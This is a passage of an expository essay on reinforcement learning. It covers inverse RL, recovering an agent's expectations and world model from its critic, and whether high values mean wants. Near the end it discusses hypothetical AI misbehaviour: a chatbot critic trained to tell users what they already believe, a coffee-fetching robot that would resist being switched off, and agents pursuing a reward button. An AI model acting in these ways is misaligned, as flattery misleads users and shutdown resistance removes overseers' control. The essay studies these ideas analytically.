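where the marks belong to the second agent. The left side is observable. With 100 states and 5 actions, this makes 500 linear equations for 200 unknowns. If the two settings differ enough, the equations determine v up to a constant, and the reward follows from v. The constant stays open because adding the same amount to every reward changes no choice.

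The earlier choice between a reward now and a larger one three steps later shows the theorem at work. Assume a temperature of 1, no other rewards, and two unknown amounts, x for the late reward and y for the early one. An agent with a γ of 0.9 waits 41.2 percent of the time, and one with 0.95 waits 57.1 percent of the time. The log odds of waiting are γ³x − y, so

0.729x − y = −0.355 and 0.857x − y = 0.287,

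which gives x = 5 and y = 4. However, if the observer estimates the two frequencies as 43 and 55 percent, the answer becomes 3.8 and 3.0. Cao and colleagues warn that errors of this kind depend on how well conditioned the equations are, that is, on how different the two situations really are.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns the theorem's condition into a test on the transition tables. For two discounts in one environment, the test requires the actions to differ enough in where they lead. The corridor fails because both actions at M end the episode, so the discount never affects the choice there.

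If the state includes something the agent can't affect, such as the weather, a bonus for sunny days changes no decision. Rolland and colleagues prove that in such cases observers can't identify the reward function, even up to a constant, no matter how many agents they observe.

In Amin and Singh (2016), *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the experimenter chooses the environments and watches an agent that always acts optimally, without an entropy bonus. With a few well-chosen environments, the experimenter can recover a state-based reward up to its scale and an added constant. No experiment can determine the scale or the constant, because changing them doesn't affect the agent's behavior in any environment.

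These results take the discount as known. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2025) studies the case where the observer must estimate both the discount and the reward. Its bound on the loss from a badly estimated reward contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which rises from 100 to 10,000 as the assumed γ goes from 0.9 to 0.99. With few demonstrations, assuming a γ lower than the agent's own often led to behaviour closer to the agent's.

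### Learning Q from demonstrations

Older methods of inverse reinforcement learning start with an estimated reward function, train a policy on it, compare that policy with the expert's recorded behaviour, and adjust the estimate. Repeating the training step makes this slow. Several newer methods learn a Q-function for the expert directly and compute the reward from it.

IQ-Learn trains a single Q-network, from which the policy and V both follow, as for any entropy-maximising agent. Training raises the implied reward Q(s,a) − γV(s′) on the expert's recorded steps, lowers V at the starting states, and in the main version penalises large squared rewards. Garg and colleagues prove that for a fixed policy each Q corresponds to exactly one reward function, so searching over Q instead of rewards excludes no reward function. The recovered reward still may not be the expert's own. Kang notes that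 IQ-Learn doesn't by itself identify a unique reward, and the penalty in effect determines which candidate is selected.

Trained on one recorded expert run per task, IQ-Learn's policy scored 3,546 on the simulated robot Hopper, against the expert's 3,533. On Humanoid it scored 5,227, against the expert's 5,313 and the best competing method's 645. The recovered rewards on Hopper had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones, although a correlation doesn't detect differences in scale or a constant offset. Garg and colleagues list as a limitation that the recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, so one can't simply reuse them in another environment.

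*Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (Kalweit et al., 2020) works backwards from the ends of episodes. It assumes that the expert chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the ordinary optimal value. At the last decision of an episode, Q equals the reward, so the log odds of two actions give the difference between their rewards. The method uses these rewards to calculate the values needed one step earlier, and repeats this back to the start.

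Kalweit and colleagues describe this as recovering the true reward in closed form, but their appendix shows that only n − 1 of the n equations for a state with n actions are independent. For an agent that goes on from M 80 percent of the time, the equations imply that the reward for going on is log 4 = 1.39 higher than the reward for quitting. The solution with the smallest values is +0.69 for going on and −0.69 for quitting. Rewards of 10 and 0 would produce the same behaviour at a temperature of 7.2, so the record is consistent with both.

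The test used Objectworld, a 32 by 32 grid with coloured objects that determine the reward. It measured how much value an agent loses under the true reward by following the policy that the learned reward implies. With 1.7 million recorded steps, the loss was 0.09 for the version that knows the dynamics, 1.47 for the version that learns from samples, and 11.58 for a standard older method. The running times were 1.8 minutes, 21 minutes and 8 hours, respectively. With up to 256 short demonstrations, an older method with a neural network did better.

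In a driving simulator, an agent trained on the recovered reward did much better than one trained equally long on the true reward. Kalweit and colleagues suggest that the recovered reward contains long-term information. This helps training, but it also means that the recovered reward is partly value rather than a copy of the reward the expert received at each step.

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. Trained on expert actions, the network learns which way to change an action to make it more typical of the expert. For an entropy-maximising expert, Q rises in the same direction, so the paper trains a Q-network whose slopes with respect to the action match those learned by the diffusion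 policy.

The slopes don't determine a constant in each state, just as behaviour doesn't determine v(s) in the theorem of Cao and colleagues. Another network estimates this offset by keeping the implied rewards small and requiring a value of zero after an episode ends. The inverted Bellman equation then gives a reward for each recorded step, and the program clips extreme rewards before training a reward network on them. Leaving out the offset made the results worse on every task in the comparison.

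Chen and colleagues tested their method on six tasks, including mazes, a kitchen robot and a robot hand that turns a pen, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between recovered and true rewards. The next best method reached 0.69. IQ-Learn averaged 0.53 and ranged from 0.34 to 0.65, far below its 0.99 on Hopper. The new method also took 41 to 69 percent less time than the fastest competitor on each task. However, a correlation of 0.77 accounts for only about 60 percent of the variation in the true reward, and these were tasks where the true reward was known.

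## Can a critic reveal what the agent expects to happen?

The previous section assumed known dynamics and solved the Bellman equation for the reward. An observer who knows the rewards may instead want to know where the agent expects its actions to lead. Agents trained with Q-learning or PPO never store such a forecast, although their values depend on one.

### Two routes that pay the same

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, prove that no general method can recover what a trained agent expects to happen from its values alone. In their counterexample, an agent can take either of two routes, each with a total reward of 2. The value at the start is 2 whichever route the agent expects to take, so any algorithm would receive the same input in both cases and couldn't tell which route the agent expects.

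A counterexample shows that no method works for every problem, but not how often methods fail. If the routes gave rewards of 2 and 3, an observer who knew this could tell from the value at the start which route the agent expected to take. But ties do occur in ordinary test problems, including one in the paper's experiments with Taxi, a small grid world where a cab fetches and delivers a passenger.

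The theorem also doesn't cover observers who have more than the values. With a simulator, an observer can start the agent in a given state and watch what happens. *TalkToAgent* (2025), a system that uses language models to explain an agent's decisions, generates the most probable future in this way, without retraining the agent. An observer can also examine the network's internal activations. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. They trained simple classifiers to predict the agent's later moves, square by square, from these activations, which can hold information about the future that the network's output doesn't show.

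### Belief maps

Yau and colleagues' own solution is to record the missing information during training. Next to each Q(s,a), the agent learns a belief map H(s,a), which has one entry for every state and action that may follow. The entry is the expected discounted number of times the agent will take that action in that state, so the map is a successor representation split up by action. After a step from s to s′, the program updates both tables in the same way:

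Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [ r(s,a) + γQ(s′,a*) − Q(s,a) ]

H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + η [ 1(s,a) + γH(s′,a*) − H(s,a) ]

Here a* is the action with the highest Q-value in s′, and 1(s,a) is a map that is 1 at the current state and action and 0 everywhere else.

Multiplying each entry of H(s,a) by the reward for that state and action and adding up the results gives Q(s,a). This is true at the start if both tables begin at zero. If it is true before an update, the same calculation turns 1(s,a) into r(s,a) and H(s′,a*) into Q(s′,a*), so the update to H becomes the update to Q and the equality still holds. It therefore holds throughout training, and H accounts for the agent's current Q-values, including wrong ones.

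The guarantee covers only tables that start at zero. In deep Q-learning, separate networks learn Q and the map, each with its own errors, so the product may no longer match Q.

In the version of the corridor where the prize has its own square, with a γ of 0.9, the map for going on from M has an entry of 0.9 for that square if the path is certain, and 0.72 if it succeeds 80 percent of the time. With a prize of 8 in the first case and 10 in the second, Q is 7.2 in both, even though the maps differ.

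Yau and colleagues also used the maps to find out why an agent played blackjack badly. With a hand of 7 against a dealer's 5, one more card can't take the total past 21. The agent, trained on a small, fixed store of past experience, expected to go bust anyway and stopped taking cards too early. Its Q-values would have shown only that it rated another card poorly.

A NeurIPS reviewer noted that simulating the agent is easy and asked what the maps add when the agent's implicit model matches the real environment. The blackjack agent's model doesn't match, but the reviewer pointed out that such cases can be engineered and wanted evidence from realistic ones, as did the meta-review. The objection is fair but limited. A simulation shows what will happen to the blackjack agent but doesn't explain why it chooses to stop, which the map does by showing what training has led the agent to expect.

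A full map of what the agent expects needs an entry for every state and action, which is too many for a large problem. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) retrained Atari agents to predict each of the next N rewards separately, with little effect on their play (*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*). Such a critic shows when the agent expects a reward and how large it expects the reward to be, but not where it expects to be when the reward arrives.

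### Worlds that one critic can't tell apart

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call two models of an environment value equivalent if they yield the same Bellman updates for a given set of value functions and policies. This helps with planning, because a program can use a simpler model that still gives the right values. Grimm and colleagues argue that value equivalence helps explain the success of MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans with a learned model. But it is an obstacle for an observer who wants to know how the world works, because models with different dynamics can give the same values.

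*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues) gives the example of a maze where the agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal. The optimal value of a square is γᵈ, where d is its distance from the goal. If γ is 0.9, every square three steps from the goal has a value of 0.729. An action's Q-value shows whether the action brings the agent closer to the goal, but if five squares are three steps from the goal, the Q-value can't show which of them the action leads to.

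One critic can be enough to identify the next state when no other state has the same value. *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions* (Adamczyk, 2025) considers deterministic worlds, where each action has a single outcome, and assumes that the observer knows the reward and γ. By the Bellman equation, the next state's value is then (Q(s,a) − r(s,a))/γ. If only one state has that value, it must be the next state. In the small-prize corridor, walking from S has a Q of 7.2 and no reward, so it must lead to a state with a value of 8, which is M. If several states share the value, a critic for another reward gives a second list of candidates, and the true next state is on both lists. In the maze, perhaps only one of the five squares is also six steps from a second goal.

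Chance makes the ambiguity much harder to avoid, because it no longer depends on ties. Suppose going on from M leads to one of three squares that pay 10, 5 and 0, and the critic values going on at 5. Even if the observer knows all three rewards, that value is consistent with a guaranteed 5, an even chance of 10 or 0, and an equal chance of all three. Unevenly spaced rewards would still leave a range of answers, because the observer has two equations (the average reward is 5 and the probabilities sum to 1) for three unknown probabilities.

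Comparing critics with different discounts shows when a reward will come, but that doesn't help here because every possible reward arrives at the same moment. Letcher and colleagues prove more generally that, for any number of states from four up, there are worlds where the Q-values for a single reward function don't determine the dynamics, even if they cover every policy at every discount.

### P-learning

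More reward functions do help. Many agents now train on a range of goals, each with its own reward function, and learn a Q for each goal. Letcher and colleagues assume rewards that depend on the state where a step ends, so the Bellman equation for goal g is

Q(s,a,g) = Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) M(g,s′),  where M(g,s′) = r(s′,g) + γV(s′,g).

The observer can compute every M(g,s′) from the rewards, the discount, the Q-values and the policy for each goal. For a given state and action, the only unknowns are the probabilities of the next states. Each goal contributes one linear equation, and together they form the system

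M P = Q,

where M has a row for each goal and a column for each state.

Q-learning keeps the world fixed and adjusts the values until they satisfy the Bellman equation. Letcher and colleagues' method, P-learning, keeps the values fixed and adjusts a guess about the world. With a table of probabilities, each update is

P ← P − α Mᵀ(MP − Q),

where α is a small step size and Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped. The authors prove that the updates converge to

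P∞ = M⁺Q + (I − M⁺M) P₀.

M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, which generalizes the inverse to every matrix, and P₀ is the initial guess. The first term is the part of the answer that the values determine, and the second is the part of the initial guess that they can't correct. The second term is zero if the columns of M are linearly independent, because M⁺M is then the identity.

The three squares beyond M show how much the first guess can matter. With one goal, M is the row (10, 5, 0) and Q is 5. A first guess of one third for each square already gives 5, so P-learning never changes it, even if the true probabilities are 0.5, 0 and 0.5. If the first guess is 1, 0 and 0, P-learning converges to 0.6, −0.2 and 0, which also give 5 but aren't valid probabilities. Letcher and colleagues avoid invalid probabilities by moving the estimate to the nearest valid ones after each update, or by using a network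 that can output only valid ones.

A second goal gives a reward of 1 for the best square and 0 for the others. If going on actually has an even chance of leading to the best or the last square, its Q for this goal is 0.5, which is the probability of reaching the best square. That probability already accounts for the whole Q of 5 under the first goal, so the middle square has probability 0 and the last has 0.5. Each goal's Q averages a different known reward over the same unknown probabilities, and enough different averages determine those probabilities.

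### How many goals are enough?

In a deterministic world with finitely many states, one goal is enough for almost every reward function. "Almost every" means that if rewards were drawn at random from a continuous range, ties would have probability zero. Designers prefer round numbers, though, so ties do occur, as in a maze that gives a reward only at the goal. Adding a little random noise to each state's reward removes them.

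When actions have random outcomes, Letcher and colleagues' guarantee requires as many goals as there are states, again for almost every choice of rewards. If an action can lead to at most N states, N − 1 goals are enough when the observer knows which states those are, and 2N − 1 are enough when the observer doesn't. The example beyond M has three possible squares and needed two goals.

These results assume exact values. For deterministic worlds, the proof still holds if errors are below Δ/(2(1 + γm)), where m is the number of actions and Δ is the smallest difference between two columns of M. In a maze with four actions and a γ of 0.99, squares 50 and 51 steps from the goal differ in value by only 0.006, so errors would have to be below about 0.0006, and few learned critics are that accurate.

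The experiments did better than the guarantees. Letcher and colleagues trained agents on FourRooms, a grid with 68 open squares, and extracted a model of the dynamics from their Q-values. They then planned inside the extracted model for goals that the agents had not trained on, and tested the resulting policies in the real grid:

| Variant | What happens when the agent moves | Training goals | Return on new goals |
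|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | It goes where it chose to go | 1 | Optimal |
| Windy | Half the time it veers 90 degrees to one side | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal |
| Teleporting | Four squares send it to a random square in the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal |

Extraction was easier in the first two variants because the single goal in the deterministic grid had noise in its rewards, and the windy-grid extraction considered only the agent's square and its four neighbours as possible next states. The teleporting result is more surprising because the theorem requires 68 goals. A probable reason is that 64 of the 68 squares have only one outcome per action, and the extraction allowed only valid probabilities.

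Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, has continuous states, for which the theory requires goals that cover the whole space. The agent trained on only four goals, each a position for the fingertip. Its Q-values were rough (normalised squared error 0.57), yet the extracted model's error was only 0.00012. This gap may arise because P-learning depends on neighbouring values fitting together, and errors that neighbouring states share largely cancel in the Bellman equation. The model network also predicts a change to add to the current state, so it starts from the reasonable guess that little moves in one step. The planning test is stronger evidence, because policies planned inside the model came close to optimal at reaching a set speed of rotation, although no training goal had rewarded speed.

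In MountainCar, where an underpowered car must rock its way up a hill, the team trained one agent on positions and another on speeds. The models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics, so they share most of their error, which may come from the extraction method.

On Reacher, Letcher and colleagues compared 42 sizes of Q-network, with ten runs of each. The networks that collected more reward also yielded more accurate models, with a rank correlation of 0.98. This is one task, and the result doesn't show that the agents use a model, since they act on their Q-values and the model has to be extracted separately.

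### One reward or several

In the previous section's two corridors, one with a certain prize of 8 and the other with an 80 percent chance of a prize of 10, the first critic outputs 8 for going on from M. A second critic, trained on a reward of 1 for reaching the prize, whatever its size, outputs 1 for the same action in the first corridor and 0.8 in the second. Dividing the first critic's 8 by these numbers gives the prizes, 8 and 10.

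Training the second critic requires steps from the environment, so an observer who has only the finished first critic can't construct it. This is why the two papers don't contradict each other. Yau and colleagues show that the values for a single reward can be too little to reveal what the agent expects to happen. Letcher and colleagues start from values for several rewards, and they also know the rewards, the policies and the discount.

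Their methods are more similar than they look. Each entry in a belief map is an action value for a reward that is 1 for taking a particular action in a particular state and 0 otherwise. An agent with belief maps has therefore learned values for one goal per state-action pair, all under the same policy. Letcher and colleagues prove that when one policy serves every goal and every state is a goal, M always contains enough information to determine the dynamics. The map predicts only the agent's own behaviour, while the extracted dynamics also predict what would follow from other behaviour.

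Both methods produce the future that the learned values imply, which can differ from the real one. If the values are wrong, P-learning finds the world in which they would be most accurate. For the blackjack agent, that would be a game in which players go bust more often than they do in real blackjack.

An observer who sees actions but no values needs still more goals. Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, asks what one can learn from the best actions alone, given for every possible reward function. If rewards depend only on the state and action, even this complete list doesn't fully determine the dynamics. With 68 states, four actions and no impossible transitions, the dynamics contain 18,224 free numbers, and 4,556 of them remain undetermined. Rewards that depend on the next state usually determine all of them, because rewarding one particular outcome can test how likely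 it is.

The method in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) requires only that the agent be competent at goals with many stages, not that it take the best actions. It offers the agent a choice between two such goals and infers from the agent's first action which goal is more likely to succeed. If an agent achieves at least 80 percent of the best possible success rate on goals with up to 101 stages, its choices determine a transition probability of 0.8 to within 0.063. The method recovers nothing about the dynamics from an agent that is good only at goals for the very next step, even if it is optimal at them.

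### Testing one expectation at a time

Many critics have only one reward and output only V, but an observer can still test whether such a critic reflects a particular rule of its environment. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) did this in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, using a PPO agent in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as mining a diamond, which requires an iron pickaxe.

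The team took 3,483 states in which the agent was about to mine its first diamond. They edited the critic's input to remove the diamond, the pickaxe or both, and left everything else unchanged. In 95.6 percent of the states, the critic valued the original input above all three edited versions. The same was true for iron, which requires a stone pickaxe, in 87.7 percent of 6,567 states. A critic that had merely linked diamonds with reward would have valued them without the pickaxe too.

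To pass Naderi and colleagues' test, a critic needs only to have learned that a diamond and a pickaxe together come before a reward. Many different dynamics would produce the same values, so the evidence supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that the critic contains an implicit model of the world. The test also checks only rules that the observer already knows.

The test can also miss a rule the critic has learned. The agent needs a wood pickaxe to mine stone, but the critic typically gives a state with stone a lower value when the agent has the pickaxe than when it doesn't. Tools are a sign that the agent has already collected some of the game's limited rewards. When Naderi and colleagues gave the agent the inventory from late in an episode, the value fell at both an early and a late moment in 89.1 percent of 10,000 episodes. Because stone is so common, this drop outweighs any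 value the pickaxe adds, so the test fails whether or not the critic has learned the rule.

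## Does a high value mean that the agent wants to be in that state?

The Crafter critic gives a state a higher value when it contains both a diamond and an iron pickaxe. This is different from saying that the agent wants to be in such states, because a value is a forecast of training reward, while a want shows in what an agent would choose and what it would give up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory equates desiring something with a disposition to act. In the theory's refined form, this is a disposition to take whatever actions one believes will bring the thing about.

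Suppose two agents each receive a reward of 1 per apple, with a γ of 0.9. One lives in an orchard and eats an apple at every step, so its value is 10. The other lives on a heath and finds an apple once every ten steps on average, so its value is 1. The values differ because the orchard is a better place to find apples. It would be odd to conclude that the first agent wants apples ten times as much, since both would give up any amount of reward below 1 for an extra apple.

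### The value curve for Seaquest

In the Atari game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine and shoots enemies. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* plots a trained network's value estimate over 30 frames of play. The value jumps when an enemy appears on the left of the screen. The agent fires a torpedo, and the value peaks just before the torpedo hits. Once the enemy disappears, the value falls to roughly where it started.

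The curve is easy to explain as a forecast of reward. Suppose the value with no enemy in sight is 5 and γ is 0.99. In training every hit counts as a reward of 1, so the value is 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95 one step before the hit and 5 again after it. The agent has lost nothing, because it has collected the reward included in the higher value. The curve would be strange as a record of what the agent wants, because the agent would be glad to see an enemy and then make itself worse off by destroying it.

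The peak also depends on the agent leaving the state. If the game froze with the torpedo one step from its target, the agent would never receive a reward and the true value would be 0. Similarly, M's value of 8 in the small-prize corridor comes entirely from the step out of M. A state can therefore have a high value even if the agent leaves it as fast as it can.

The researchers chose that segment as an illustration, but a later study of the same game found a mismatch in the other direction. *Graying the black box* (2016) examined a deep Q-learning agent that scored about 5,000 points in Seaquest, against about 100,000 for human experts. At the start of the game, the agent immediately receives 20 points for an enemy. A rescued diver is worth 50 points at the start and up to 1,000 later, but the agent receives them only when the submarine surfaces with six divers on board. The agent's value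 estimates did not rise when a diver was within reach or already on board, and it sometimes shot at divers as if they were enemies. The low values fit the agent's behaviour, but they would be a misleading guide to what the game rewards.

### Choices depend on differences

An agent that acts on Q-values compares the actions available in its current state, so adding the same number to all their Q-values changes the state's value but not the agent's choices. The number can differ from state to state, as it did with the shaping potentials.

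Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a network that makes this division explicit. One stream outputs a single number for the state, the other outputs a number for each action, and the network adds them to get the Q-values. Training on Q-values alone can't settle the split, because adding a constant to the first stream and subtracting it from the second leaves every sum the same. The researchers therefore subtract the average of the action numbers:

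Q(s,a) = V(s) + [ A(s,a) − average of A(s,·) ]

This makes training more stable, but the "value" stream now outputs the plain average of the Q-values. For M in the small-prize corridor, where the Q-values are 8 and 0, it would output 4. An agent that always goes on has a value of 8 there. The agent needs only the second stream to choose an action.

In Seaquest, the best action's Q-value exceeded the second best's by only about 0.04 on average, or about 0.3 percent of the average state value of about 15. In Enduro, a racing game, Wang, Schaul and colleagues also measured how strongly each pixel affected each stream. The value stream responded to the score and the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear. The action stream responded little to the picture until a car was immediately in front. They show only two moments of play, but these illustrate that the features that raise or lower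 a value can differ from those that decide an action.

The gap in Seaquest can be small even if the agent cares a lot about how the game goes. A Q-value assumes that the agent takes one action and then returns to its usual policy, so most mistakes lower the return only slightly. Suppose the agent in the small-prize corridor could also wait at S for a step. With a γ of 0.99, walking on is worth 7.92 and waiting is worth 7.84, a gap of only 0.08 when the prize is 8. To find out how much the agent wants the prize, an experimenter has to offer an alternative that rules it out. At M, the agent would give up the prize only for a guaranteed reward above 8.

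The word "high" also has no fixed meaning for values. In a task that never ends, adding 1 to every reward raises every value by 100 when γ is 0.99, without changing the agent's choices. If the agent can end the episode, the added reward does matter, because it makes continuing more attractive. In the cliff-walking task, each step gives a reward of −1, so even the states on the best route have negative values until the agent reaches the goal.

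### Means, luck and missing alternatives

An agent may value a state highly only because of what it leads to. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test of intention based on choices. An agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if another action that was guaranteed to cause the same outcome would be just as good for the agent. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends their growth.

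The test separates outcomes that a single value combines. In another of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. The state after the fire has a high value for Bob and includes both the payment and the wrecked car. If the payment were guaranteed without a fire, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the payment. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

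The definition deliberately counts means as intended. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans and to resist being switched off before it has finished, since it would skip any step that was guaranteed to happen without it. In the corridor, the agent intends to reach M by this test, because waiting at S would be as good as walking if it were certain to put the agent at M just as soon. But M is only a means, because the agent would have no reason to go there if it could get the prize just as soon by staying at S. The critic's output for M is 8 in either case, because it covers only what happens once the agent is there.

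A high value can also come from luck. If a machine gives the agent a reward of 10 whatever it does next, the value is 10 and every advantage is 0, so the agent's actions there can't reveal a preference. People also want things they can't influence, such as a committee's decision in their favour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that such cases are a problem for action-based theories of desire. Defenders of these theories answer either that these are mere wishes or that people are disposed to act on them but have no opportunity to do so. The agent may well want the 10, but the high value is no evidence of that beyond what the reward function already provides.

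An agent can strongly want an outcome even when the value of its current state is low. Ward and colleagues describe a surgical robot whose patient will certainly die without an operation and will probably die with one. If survival gives a reward of 1 and the operation succeeds one time in twenty, the value of the state is 0.05. The robot still operates to save the patient. A second robot that watches over a healthy patient may be in a state with a value of 1 and not need to do anything.

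### Value as a derived preference

An agent that maximises expected return does prefer high-value states in one sense. Suppose it can move to either of two states, with zero reward for either move. Each move is worth γ times the value of the state it leads to, so the agent moves to the state with the higher V. The Bellman equation for optimal values already contains this rule, since the best action is the one with the highest expected reward plus discounted value of the next state.

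A shopper has no use for a budget except to buy things with it, but still prefers a larger budget because it buys a better basket of goods. In economics, the indirect utility function ranks combinations of budget and prices by the best basket they allow. The optimal value function similarly ranks states by the best future each allows.

The reply also gives differences in value a precise meaning. Staying on the heath is worth 1 to the agent, and moving to the orchard, which takes one step, is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the agent would accept an immediate penalty of up to 8 to move. Gambles give the same scale, since an agent is indifferent between a state worth 8 and a gamble with an 80 percent chance of a state worth 10 and a 20 percent chance of one worth 0. Decision theorists measure the strength of preferences in much this way, deriving it from a large enough set of choices between pairs of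 options.

For an observer with a real critic, the argument holds only if, among other conditions, the critic is accurate. An agent that chooses by an inaccurate critic still takes the state with the higher output, but this may not bring it more reward. For example, the agent in *Graying the black box* might give up a submarine full of divers for a screen with one more enemy. When an agent chooses among many states, the one with the highest output is also likely to be one that the critic overestimates.

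Value estimates also show which state is better for the agent only if the dynamics and the policy stay as they were in training. For the hesitant agent, M has an on-policy value of 8, so a guaranteed reward of 9 that arrives at the same time is the better choice. If the agent stopped hesitating, M would be worth 10 and would be the better choice. The critic's estimate of 8 is therefore a guide to what is best only if the agent keeps hesitating. Similarly, in chess, the preference for a sharp position over a quiet one lasts only as long as the opponent keeps making mistakes.

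"At no cost" has to mean without losing any of the reward that trained the critic, including bonuses. With the earlier shaping potential of 5 at M, the critic outputs 3 for M and 7.2 for S. If an agent compares these outputs when offered a move to either square with no reward or penalty, it picks S, which is further from the prize. It would pick M if the move also gave the shaping reward, as every step did in training. So the offset can change a choice between moves offered from outside the task, even though it changed no choice within it.

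Finally, the agent must use the critic when it acts. Butlin compares how several designs do this in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, a talk about whether AI systems could have experiences that feel good or bad. AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, applies its value network to possible future positions, and the results affect which moves it plays. A deep Q-learning agent's outputs lead directly to an action, and Butlin likens them to feelings of motivation. PPO's critic influences behaviour only through training.

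Even when every condition holds, the preference is derived from expected reward. Knowing that a shopper would rather have 100 euros than 50 doesn't reveal what the shopper likes to buy. Similarly, an agent's preference for the orchard over the heath doesn't show whether it goes there for the apples, the shade or a training bonus for novelty.

### Does the critic hold an agent's values?

Some writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, treat the critic as the part of an agent that contains its goals. Towards_Keeperhood takes this view in *Advanced Intro to AI Alignment*, a series of posts from 2025 and 2026. One post, *What Values May an AI Learn?*, describes an imagined chatbot with three parts. An actor proposes a reply, a model predicts how the user will respond, and a critic reads the model's internal activity and outputs a score. If the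 score is high, the chatbot sends the reply. Otherwise, the actor looks for a better one. People rate the replies, and the critic learns to predict the ratings.

In this design, the critic takes part in every choice, so the derived preference is real. The post considers what such a critic would learn to favour. Suppose the raters punish false statements they notice. A critic that lowers the score whenever a reply contradicts the model's own beliefs would predict the ratings fairly well. A critic that lowers the score whenever a reply contradicts the user's beliefs would predict them better, because it would also be right in cases where the user is mistaken. The two rules are about equally simple, so training would tend to produce the second, and the chatbot would tell people what they already think.

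This argument compares replies to the same message, where the objections to inferring wants from values are weakest. It would not show that the chatbot wants to be in high-scoring conversations, since some users are easier to please. The post also says that current language models have no separate model, actor and critic, and that their habits initially come from human text. According to a comment on the post, a critic's categories may not match human ones, because the critic has to fit only the reward signal, while an AI system's model of the world has to fit the same world that people live in.

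Others apply the same idea to people, treating the brain's dopamine system as a critic and human values as its learned estimates of future reward. The usual counterexample is heroin, which would be intensely rewarding but which most people don't want. This is evidence against equating wants with reward, but less clearly against equating them with learned estimates, because the critic of someone who has never taken heroin has had no chance to learn a high value for it.

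Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, rejects the assumption that trained agents aim at reward. Turner argued that "reward is not the optimization target", and the writer Gwern replied that for a broad range of algorithms it is. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on a discussion forum, sets out their dispute. Turner's argument concerns methods such as PPO, where reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. A robot that receives reward for putting rubbish in a bin gets better at noticing rubbish, picking it up and carrying it to the bin. To learn this, the robot need not care about the reward, or take it when someone offers it without any rubbish to clear.

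If Turner is right, a perfectly accurate critic can still measure something that the agent doesn't pursue. One robot might care about a clean room and another about the button that delivers the reward. As long as both clear rubbish in the same way, they have the same training record, and the same critic fits both. Their behaviour differs only when they can get the clean room without the button, or the button without the clean room. The argument is weaker for agents that search for high-value actions while they run, as Q-learning agents and programs like AlphaGo do. But these agents pursue the learned estimate, which can differ from the reward.

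*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes an agent that acts on desires defined over its own model of the world, while a separate training process keeps adjusting those desires to match the reward. The system as a whole maximises reward, but the agent inside it pursues what it desires at the moment. The distinction matters most between adjustments or in new situations, when the agent's desires may not match the reward.

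A related dispute in neuroscience is whether the brain represents values at all. Some researchers prefer to explain animal behaviour with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and appear to need no values. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, reply that these methods need values for learning, though not for acting. The simplest one, REINFORCE, learns from raw returns without a critic, but each return is a one-sample estimate of an action's Q-value, which the method uses once and discards.

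The immediate reward can't generally replace the return. In the corridor, the step from S gives no reward, so a method that used only immediate reward would never learn to take it. Immediate reward is enough in tasks with a single decision, where reward and value are the same. Such tasks are common in behavioural experiments, and Fox and Loewenstein suspect that this has helped create the impression that policy-gradient methods don't use values.

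On their account, value comes from the objective of maximizing expected discounted reward, regardless of the algorithm used. Value is therefore a poor sign of wanting, because an observer can calculate it for any system with a reward function, a policy and an environment, including one that acts at random and never learns. Classical value also exists only under assumptions such as exponential discounting and indifference to risk, and researchers have challenged each of these assumptions for animals. Without these assumptions, an agent can abandon a plan that it valued, as in the gym example.

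### Desire as reward learning

A few philosophers connect desire with learning instead of action, which brings them closer to the view that critics contain desires. Timothy Schroeder, developing an idea of Fred Dretske's, holds that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. An awkward consequence, noted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a creature that could neither move nor feel would still have desires, as long as it could represent things and learn in the right way.

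Applying this theory to a critic requires distinguishing rewards from other things that drive learning. In TD learning, arriving at M drives learning even though that step gives no reward. If everything that drives learning counted as desired, every valued state would be desired, including those that are only means to something else. Nomy Arpaly and Schroeder avoid this by tying desire to what the reward system treats as a reward when it is received. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, argues that desire should instead be tied to the reward the system expects, which is close to placing desire in the critic.

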